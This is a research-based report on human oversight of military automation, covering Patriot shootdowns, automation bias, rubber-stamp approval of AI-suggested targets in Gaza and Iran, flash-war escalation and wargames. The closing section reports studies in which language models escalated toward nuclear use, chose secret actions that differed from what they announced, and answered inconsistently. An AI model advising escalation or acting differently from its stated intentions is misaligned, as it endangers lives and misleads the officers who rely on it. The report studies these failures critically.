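The general who asked for Hawley's help after the shootdowns described an operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People find it hard to stay alert when nothing happens. The more reliable a machine is, the less often its supervisors see it fail, so they check less and lose practice at taking over. When something goes wrong, they are slower to notice and must then work out what is happening before they can do anything useful.

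Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers varied how thoroughly they said the analyst or system had been tested. Assigning the advice at random let them separate its influence from the difficulty of the picture.

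People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI could therefore make operators worse at supervising it, by replacing their suspicion with confidence before they learn where the system fails. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because it compared people who already differed in what they knew and did not train anyone.

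The participants were also members of the public who faced no danger and had no commander to answer to. Evidence from soldiers would be more relevant, but much of the available research measures their attitudes rather than their behavior. The Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2026) includes an article by Paul Lushenko on American troops' "uneasy partnership" with AI. Troops who say they distrust AI may still approve its suggestion when they have a minute to decide and believe a missile is coming. Training could make them better than the public at catching errors, or worse if it resembles the training the Patriot crews received.

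### One commander, a hundred robots

Supervision looks more promising when the supervisor's job is to direct the machines. DARPA's OFFSET programme developed swarms of small drones and ground robots to help infantry in cities, and tested them at US Army urban training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured how hard it was for one person, the "swarm commander", to direct a mixed swarm of more than 100 vehicles.

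According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, the commander rated their workload every ten minutes during the final field exercise and wore sensors that recorded physical signs of effort. An algorithm combined five components of workload, including mental effort, looking and speaking, into one estimate and compared it with a threshold for overload.

The estimate crossed that threshold frequently, but the commander still completed the missions, often in difficult conditions. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that the overload lasted only a few minutes at a time. The university announced that one person could supervise the swarm without "an undue workload", which understates how often the commander was overloaded. A few minutes of overload may not matter when robots are searching a building,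 but the Patriot crew had only one minute to decide, and a commander overloaded during that minute would have been little use.

The commander could control 100 robots because the robots did not need approval for each action. The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* explains that the commander selected a "play", a ready-made plan for a group of robots, and then made minor adjustments. If each of 100 robots made one choice a minute, a commander approving them all would have 0.6 seconds for each. If each play instead directed 20 robots for ten minutes, the commander would need to start only five plays in that time, or one every two minutes.

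A commander can control more robots by directing them in groups, but no longer sees what each robot is about to do. The study measured workload and mission success. It did not establish how often a commander would notice that one robot among 100 had picked the wrong target.

The "one person" figure also leaves out many people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the work between a commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition, an officer in charge of field operations, and support staff. The commander set the objectives and changed the plan as the mission progressed, but did not directly command the robots. An army that copied this arrangement would give its commander time to think, but it would need several people to run the swarm.

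### When approval becomes a formality

Two publications from 2026 argue that human oversight of fast weapons tends to become routine approval. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in April that time pressure makes operators less likely to examine a recommendation, so they end up approving decisions instead of making them. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argued that reviewers lose most of the time the machine saved if they redo its work, but can't tell whether it was right if they don't. It predicted that reviewers under pressure will sign off, leaving the army with a slower system that is no safer.

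The Cipher Brief's best example comes from Microsoft, which used engineers in China to maintain American government systems and hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the changes for them. No weapons or AI were involved. The escorts were there to satisfy a rule. They often didn't understand the code they were entering, and more time would not have given them the expertise to object.

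The dilemma does not always hold, because checking an answer is often much quicker than finding it. A reviewer can ask an air controller whether a friendly jet is on that route without repeating Patriot's calculations, and that one independent fact can be enough to stop a mistaken shot. The argument is strongest where no such fact is available, or where the reviewer has too many cases to have time to ask.

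Routine approval is also hard to detect from outside. If software is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who approves everything without looking will also be right 99 times in 100, and will finish sooner than a careful colleague. Airport security partly addresses this problem with software that sometimes inserts a fake image of a weapon into an X-ray to test whether the screener notices. Armies could similarly insert false targets during exercises, but doing so in a live air defence system would be unwise.

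ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation and gain little after about seven. Part of its evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, but recognising a traffic situation is a much more familiar task than deciding whether a radar track is an aircraft or a missile.

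The Patriot cases also fit ARI's proposal less well than ARI suggests. ARI says the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds and cites Hawley, but Hawley gives no such figure, and the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute. A five-second minimum would have made no difference to them or to the crew of the Vincennes, who had about four minutes. ARI does say that time is necessary but not sufficient. Its other conditions, taken from *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems, are that operators must understand how the system works, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's output. In these two accidents, those conditions mattered more than a few extra seconds.

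### Deciding beforehand, and the cost of waiting

One reply is that people don't have to judge each shot if they set good limits and goals in advance. The Tornado case strongly supports this. Before the war, planners could have narrowed the classification criteria to Iraqi weapons, loaded the missing codes, and routed returning aircraft away from the batteries. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for the same reason. Any of these steps would have reduced the risk without requiring a frightened crew to decide faster.

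The Hornet case shows how a limit can fail. The rule to keep the launchers on standby was also set beforehand, and it depended on everyone remembering what "ready" would do in automatic mode. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence it. To control a machine through limits, commanders need a machine that accepts finer settings than on and off, and crews who know exactly what each setting does.

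The other reply is that slow review can also kill people. After Patriot shot down the Hornet, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's use in the war, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, and Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that needed to be intercepted.

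Delaying a launch for human review could have led to many deaths. In February 1991, during the previous war with Iraq, a software timing error kept a Patriot battery from engaging a Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The two mistaken shootdowns in 2003 killed three people. Human delay did not cause the 1991 deaths, but a missile that gets through while an officer waits for permission does the same damage. A review step that prevents one mistaken shootdown but lets one such missile through probably leads to more deaths than it prevents.

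This argument applies best to missile defence, where a delay of seconds can do harm. It is much weaker for a planned attack on a building, which can usually wait a day. In cyber defence, it depends on whether someone can undo the action. An administrator can usually remove a bad patch, whereas an interceptor's hit is irreversible. According to an industry tracker cited by The Cipher Brief, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell below one day in 2026, so a patch that waits two days for approval may arrive too late.

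The Cipher Brief recommends either slowing the system or narrowing its task so that people have a real role, or admitting that the machine decides and holding its developers and commanders responsible. The second option is often more honest for a ship under attack. Hawley has criticised Patriot's automation for decades but still thinks a high level of it is necessary against a mass missile attack, because operators checking each shot would be overwhelmed.

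## Did AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran leave time for human judgement?

In both wars a person formally approved the strikes, but sometimes after very little checking. Israeli intelligence officers told a journalist that they spent about 20 seconds checking each man in Gaza whom software had marked as a militant. The Israeli military disputes their account. In Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day, including a primary school that their records still listed as part of a naval base. Nearly all the evidence suggests that the school was hit because nobody had rechecked the old record. Officials disagree about whether reliance on AI contributed.

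Both armies used decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves a person to approve each strike. A strike on a building can usually be delayed, unlike the interception of an incoming missile, so if reviewers have only seconds, their own side has usually imposed that limit.

### From sensor data to a target list

A decision-support system speeds up a long chain of work:

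1. **Collection.** Satellites, drones, radars and phone intercepts produce far more material than analysts can look at.
2. **Recognition.** Software marks objects in images, such as vehicles and launchers, or picks out phones and patterns of movement.
3. **Matching.** The system combines these findings with older records, so that a shape in a photograph and a database entry for the same spot become one item on a map.
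4. **Ranking.** It proposes targets with their coordinates, puts them in order of importance and may suggest a weapon for each.
5. **Review.** Analysts check the intelligence, lawyers check whether the attack would be legal, and a commander approves or rejects it.
6. **Assessment.** After the strike, analysts and software judge whether it worked.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A three-star commander usually gives the final approval, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), though sensitive targets can go to someone more senior.

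People do most of their checking at the fifth step, but mistakes can enter at any of the first four. A reviewer may find that a target's label, coordinates and description agree because all three came from the same old record. The reviewer may also be unable to find out why the software ranked the target highly. Viveros Alvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argued that people cannot properly understand how such systems reach their results.

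Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* recommends that commanders keep the final decision on lethal force and that AI not replace people in judging whether harm to civilians would be proportionate. But the article describes this as keeping a human "on the loop", and an army that took the phrase literally would no longer require a person to approve a strike.

### Maven

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, at first to find objects in drone video. According to Democracy Now!, Google was an early partner but left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and Palantir took over. Maven now combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports, and military staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging. During the Iran campaign it ran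 partly on Anthropic's Claude, although Anthropic and the government were by then in court over limits on Claude's use.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. According to Dataconomy, the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had already risen from $480 million in May 2024 to $1.3 billion a year later.

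The best-known staffing figure comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, an early user of Maven. Emelia Probasco of CSET reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people using the system could match the output of a targeting cell that needed roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison rests on the corps' own exercises and probably leaves out many of the analysts elsewhere who supply the data. Even if the true saving in staff were a tenth as large, it would be very large.

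Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that an operator could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. The operator may still spend as long thinking as before if the software has taken over the searching and copying that used up the rest of the time, but otherwise the operator is checking less.

The US Army wants to use AI to identify far more targets. It told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, that it had identified 55 a day with AI during a recent deployment and could reach 5,000 with more advanced tools, according to Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*. Identification is only the first step, and the Army would not necessarily be able to review or strike 5,000 targets a day.

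Reviewers matter more if the software makes many mistakes. In Pentagon data from 2024, reported by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, against 84% for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These results cast doubt on the claim by Americans for Responsible Innovation that Maven is the clearest example of automatic recognition improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors. The software has probably improved since then. But a system that is less accurate than an analyst on each image can still find more targets overall, because it looks at so many more images, and it then also produces more false ones for people to catch.

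### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military used two systems in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine activated during the 2021 fighting produced 100 a day.

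Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with the technology. They said Lavender was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. By their account, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

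About two weeks into the war, the officers said, analysts checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. Often the only check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women fighters.

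If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officers said these included police and rescue workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and people using a militant's old phone. Checking that the target was male would catch almost none of these mistakes. To notice a second-hand phone, an officer would need to check who had used it and when, which takes far longer than 20 seconds.

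The Israeli military rejected this description, saying it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and Israeli orders.

The dispute is partly about words, since a program that cross-references sources can also score people. The important disagreement is over what analysts did before approving a strike. The military described its rules and the officers described what they say happened in practice, so both could be accurate. Six first-hand accounts are good evidence that some units approved targets in seconds, but weaker evidence about the whole army, especially since nobody outside it can check the records.

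More time would not have prevented all the civilian deaths. The officers also said that in the early weeks commanders allowed strikes on a single junior militant, often at home with his family, even when they expected 15 or 20 civilians to die. If so, an officer could spend an hour correctly confirming the man's identity and still approve an attack that killed his neighbours.

### Thirteen thousand targets in a month

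The American operation against Iran, called Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. The published totals are:

| Date | Targets struck by US forces | Average per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 11 March | 5,500 | About 410 |
| After one month | 13,000 | About 440 |

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the totals for the first day and the first month, and The Washington Post gave the total for 11 March. The Post also quoted an Israeli official as saying that Israel had by then carried out more than 6,000 strikes of its own on 3,400 targets.

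People familiar with Maven's use told the Post that it suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them while the Americans were planning. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said Maven also helped choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the operation, said AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

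It is unclear how many of the first thousand targets the software found by itself. The United States had been preparing target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and added hundreds of locations only in the last few weeks. Maven may have done no more than move older targets up the list and match them with missiles.

### How many minutes for each target?

The time reviewers have for each target is

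minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes each one works) / (targets × reviews each target needs)

The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets in Iran, so the table below uses three illustrative numbers. It assumes that each person works 12 hours a day on nothing else and that each target needs one review:

| Reviewers | 100 targets a day | 400 a day | 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
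| 1 | 7 minutes | 1 minute 48 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 10 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 18 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 6 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes | 36 minutes |

If an analyst, a lawyer and a weapons specialist each have to review every target, the time for each review falls to a third of these figures. On a day like the first one in Iran, fifty people would then have 12 minutes per review.

The first two rows are close to a real case. Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm went from ten people to one. If that team had tried to review every target on the first day, the cut would have reduced its time for each from seven minutes to 43 seconds. The cut was part of a wider policy. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon started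 a civilian-protection programme in 2022 and ended it in 2025.

The table understates the review time available for targets that planners chose in advance. Ten people who reviewed the same 1,000 targets over the 30 days before the war would have more than three and a half hours for each. The table is more realistic for targets that appear during the fighting, such as a missile launcher that has just left its shelter. The average time per target also matters less if reviewers know which cases are hard, because they can clear an isolated launcher in a minute and spend several hours on a building in a town.

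### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The death toll is still uncertain. Iranian officials first gave at least 175, and Iranian state media later reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reported that a UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156 dead.

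The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and later had its own entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target. Officers at Central Command used that data to create the coordinates for the strike, people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026). Officers are supposed to check old data against recent images. The investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

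AI was considered as a possible cause of the deadly school strike in Iran, but officials told the Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more probable. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion from its own sources. It noted that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones.

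Later reports made the failure look less like an oversight. In July, three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts about this (summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

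In September, Bloomberg described the unpublished findings of the Pentagon's investigation. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists the failures the investigation identified: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives a fuller summary, although its headline goes further than the findings. An analyst had noticed the changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. Maven helped staff do in minutes what had taken hours, and some of them expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab.

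CNN's and Bloomberg's sources differ on whether the software warned staff that the intelligence was old. If it did, people overrode a correct warning. The failure is closer to automation bias if staff were relying on a warning that never came, because they trusted Maven to do a check it wasn't doing. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program, or if they were general warnings that did not mention this site.

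Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. No public evidence shows that AI put the school on the list. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on it.

The best-supported cause is therefore the old record and the failure to recheck it. Speed may also have contributed, but its effect is harder to measure. The error had been in the database for years, and anyone who looked at a recent image could have seen the sports field within minutes. Ten reviewers would have had time for that even on a day with 1,000 targets, but they may have had no instruction to look, or no reason to suspect this building among a thousand others.

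American forces made mistakes like this long before Maven. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA, using outdated maps, had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites two more cases from Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike on misidentified people that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Crootof holds the Pentagon responsible, and the earlier cases support that.

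But they don't show that the faster pace is harmless. An out-of-date entry kills people only when an army attacks the site. Suppose one entry in 500 is dangerously wrong. An air force that attacks ten targets a day will hit one of these about every 50 days, which gives it time to discover the fault and search for others like it. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit about two on the first day.

The Pentagon investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN. Associated Press (2026) noted in July that the administration had neither formally released them nor directly accepted blame. The findings were still unpublished in late September. That month the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026).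 "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir has given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts also want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This could give reviewers much more time for doubtful targets. If the software flagged 30 targets out of 1,000, ten reviewers could spend four hours on each. But they might stop looking at the other 970, and a school missing from the public map could then get less attention than before.

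### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The witnesses said that human approval might not guarantee control when software recommends targets and shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were worried about decision-support systems as well as weapons that choose their own targets.

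The notice for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon, so the people who run the system did not answer the critics' case at the hearing.

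One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later told O'Connor that armies were using these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Feldstein thought leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and the Iran war, still unfinished after nine months, supports his view. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, said in a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline that putting speed and scale first leaves very little time to verify that a target isn't civilian.

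The Pentagon defends its use of AI by saying, as Cooper did in March, that people make the final decisions and AI helps them make better ones. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* adds that Army doctrine makes commanders the final authority on targets and how much risk to accept. David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports an attack and AI that controls it.

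Deptula's distinction is clear in law and doctrine but can be hard to see in practice. Rozouvan reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of Palantir's platform can be automated to the point where an operator only has to approve a target, after which the system links the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. That approval may be a real decision if the soldier can see the target and knows the area, but a soldier who sees only a label and a button is approving the work of everyone who built the target list and updated the database.

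The Pentagon could answer much of the criticism by publishing how long its reviewers spent on each target in Iran and how many targets they rejected. A high rejection rate would show that people were stopping strikes the software had proposed, though a rate near zero would prove much less.

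## Could fast automated exchanges escalate a crisis before leaders can stop it?

Automated systems reacting to one another could in principle escalate a crisis rapidly without any leader intending it. This is called a flash war, and nobody has seen one happen. The shooting might last only minutes, but two governments would then have to decide how to respond to the deaths.

### How a flash war would unfold

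Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, made the idea widely known in *Army of None*, a 2018 book on autonomous weapons. It works roughly like this. Suppose two rival navies are patrolling the same strait during a crisis:

1. Each navy fears that its crews would react too slowly, so it lets software control its defences.
2. Jamming pushes a drone off course towards a ship. The ship's software classifies the drone as an attacker and shoots it down, as its rules require.
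3. The drone's owner has a rule to fire at any ship that attacks its forces, so its software launches a missile.
4. The first ship intercepts the missile, fires back and alerts nearby ships, whose software joins in.
5. Officers on both sides see the enemy shooting and do not know how it began.
6. Their leaders hear about it when ships are already burning.

Each side's software has followed its own rules, and the fault lies in how the two systems interact. Neither navy could have tested that interaction because each keeps its rules secret.

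Whether the shooting dies out depends on both sets of rules. Suppose one navy fires *a* shots on average for each shot it receives, and the other fires *b*. With each full round of reply and counter-reply, the number of shots changes by a factor of

a × b

If the product of the two navies' values is above 1, the shooting grows until somebody intervenes or the ammunition runs out; if it is below 1, the shooting fades. Two cautious navies with values of 0.8 have a product of 0.64, so their exchange soon ends. If one of them instead faces a navy with a value of 1.5, the product is 1.2 and the shooting grows, even though the cautious navy always answers with less than it received. Neither navy can work this out beforehand, because each knows only its own value.

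Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, uses the term "wormhole escalation" for crises that skip the usual steps between a minor clash and a major war. She told Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, that such escalation doesn't require full automation. For example, an enemy might feed false data to the software that leaders rely on and push them into a hasty decision.

A government might also give up control deliberately. In a 2019 paper, the political scientist Michael Horowitz imagined President Kennedy enforcing the 1962 blockade of Cuba with machines programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the blockade line. The threat would have been very credible because the machines would have fired without an order from Kennedy, but they would also have fired on a ship that crossed by mistake.

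### The crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre's main comparison is with the US stock market. On 6 May 2010, a fund manager's software began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to US share prices, worth about $4.1 billion. The software sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' algorithms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund manager's software sold faster.

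| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The large sale begins |
| 2:41 p.m. | Prices start to fall sharply |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | The futures exchange's automatic safeguard stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumes and futures prices begin to recover |
| About 2:47 p.m. | The Dow Jones index of large companies reaches its lowest point |
| Shortly after 3 p.m. | Most share prices are back near their earlier levels |

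At its lowest, the Dow was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and about 600 of those points had gone in five minutes. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the market losses at about $1 trillion, though the market recovered most of that within the hour. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares.

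The crash is good evidence that algorithms which each follow sensible rules can produce a result none of their owners wanted, but it is weaker evidence about war. The five-second pause worked because everyone who traded those futures used the same exchange, which could stop them all at once. Battlefields have no such safeguard, as Scharre acknowledged in Foreign Policy (2018), and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards.

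Governments would also find it harder to establish what had happened. American regulators could demand records from every firm involved but still took almost five months to publish their explanation. After a clash at sea, each government would have only its own records and perhaps a few hours before the public demanded a response.

War is safer than the market in one respect, because weapons take time to travel. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 67 seconds to cover 20 kilometres, so ten shots fired in reply to one another would take about 11 minutes. That is enough time for a captain who understood the problem to switch off the software, but hardly enough to brief a president. Cyber operations have no such delay, although the tests of AI hackers showed that a complete break-in still takes hours.

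Deception may have played a part in 2010 as well. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to misleading other traders' software with large orders he meant to cancel. Researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. In a military crisis, a third country or an armed group could similarly try to set two automated forces against each other by faking an attack.

### When people play the game

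Wargames are one way to study a kind of war that has not happened. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a game at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. Players adjusted their machines' autonomy to signal resolve, and the machines' speed then led to escalation that the players had not intended.

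This supports Horowitz's worry about Kennedy's imaginary blockade. If commanders use automatic mode to show how serious they are, they will switch it on when a crisis is at its most dangerous. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. But this was one exploratory game. It makes a route to escalation plausible but doesn't show how likely it is, and the researchers recommended playing more scenarios.

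Players at Stanford University's Hoover Institution behaved more cautiously. Keating joined one of its games in autumn 2025, playing a Chinese military leader in a crisis over Taiwan. The players could switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. It had been right 95% of the time in tests. All the groups kept a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

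In the game, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American service members. The malfunction was scripted, so it isn't evidence of how often such systems fail. The players' caution is more informative, but they were congressional-type staffers and China experts in a Washington conference room, and real Chinese commanders with missiles approaching might choose differently.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled experiment from early 2023. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the organisers randomly varied what players were told about a rival power's use of AI. This information made little difference to how the players judged the risk of escalation. According to the study, attacks that blind a rival during a crisis are a greater danger.

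### When language models play it

Since 2024, researchers have also used AI models as players in wargames. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. Most of them escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now out of date, but tests of later ones have led to similar headlines.

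The best-known later study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. It had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland in 76%. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

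All-out nuclear strikes occurred three times, but only Gemini chose one deliberately. The other two came from a rule that sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents and miscommunication. GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wide tactical nuclear campaign in the other. Its opponent could see the strike but could not know it was an accident. This resembles the flash war argument, although the researchers introduced the accidents deliberately.

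GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The model looked restrained in a slow crisis but was much less so when it was about to lose. The deadlines were set in turns, so they tested the pressure of approaching defeat, not the effect of having only seconds to decide.

The scoring also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspected that goals like this partly explained the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), they let models set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The models avoided war, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when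 the analysts told one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and couldn't tell which of their changes had made the difference. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) offered another explanation, though both could be right. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war.

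Results from two August 2026 studies show how much depends on the test:

| Study | Models | What they had to do | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 | Lead a country through a game of up to 40 turns | Tactical weapons in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson | Not named | Lead a country with free choice of moves | None until one side was told to get its way |
| Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | 9 | Choose one move against a rival that cannot retaliate | 0% to 100%, depending on the model, situation and language |
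| Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* | 8 | Pick one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

In Touchent's game a nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and five of the nine models launched in nearly every situation. In an evenly balanced contest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93% of the time when the instructions were in English but 17% when they were in Japanese, a difference a government would not want in advice on nuclear weapons.

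Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the possible answers in a different order each time. Models threatened nuclear force in 8% to 22% of answers, far more often than they recommended using it. For 24% of the escalation questions, the same model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the model might give a very different recommendation if asked again.

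None of this shows what a real government would do. Panda and Reddie argue that a game between language models produces evidence about language models, not about the people who fight wars. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a NATO Arctic wargame, found that an AI adversary could be too rational and reflect too little of the psychology and domestic politics that affect real leaders.

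The results do matter if officers ask such models for advice, as some already do. Keating reports that the commander of US forces in South Korea regularly consults ChatGPT about command decisions. Even then, the danger would be a bad recommendation, which a person would have time to reject, unlike the automated exchanges in a flash war.

### Minutes of nuclear warning

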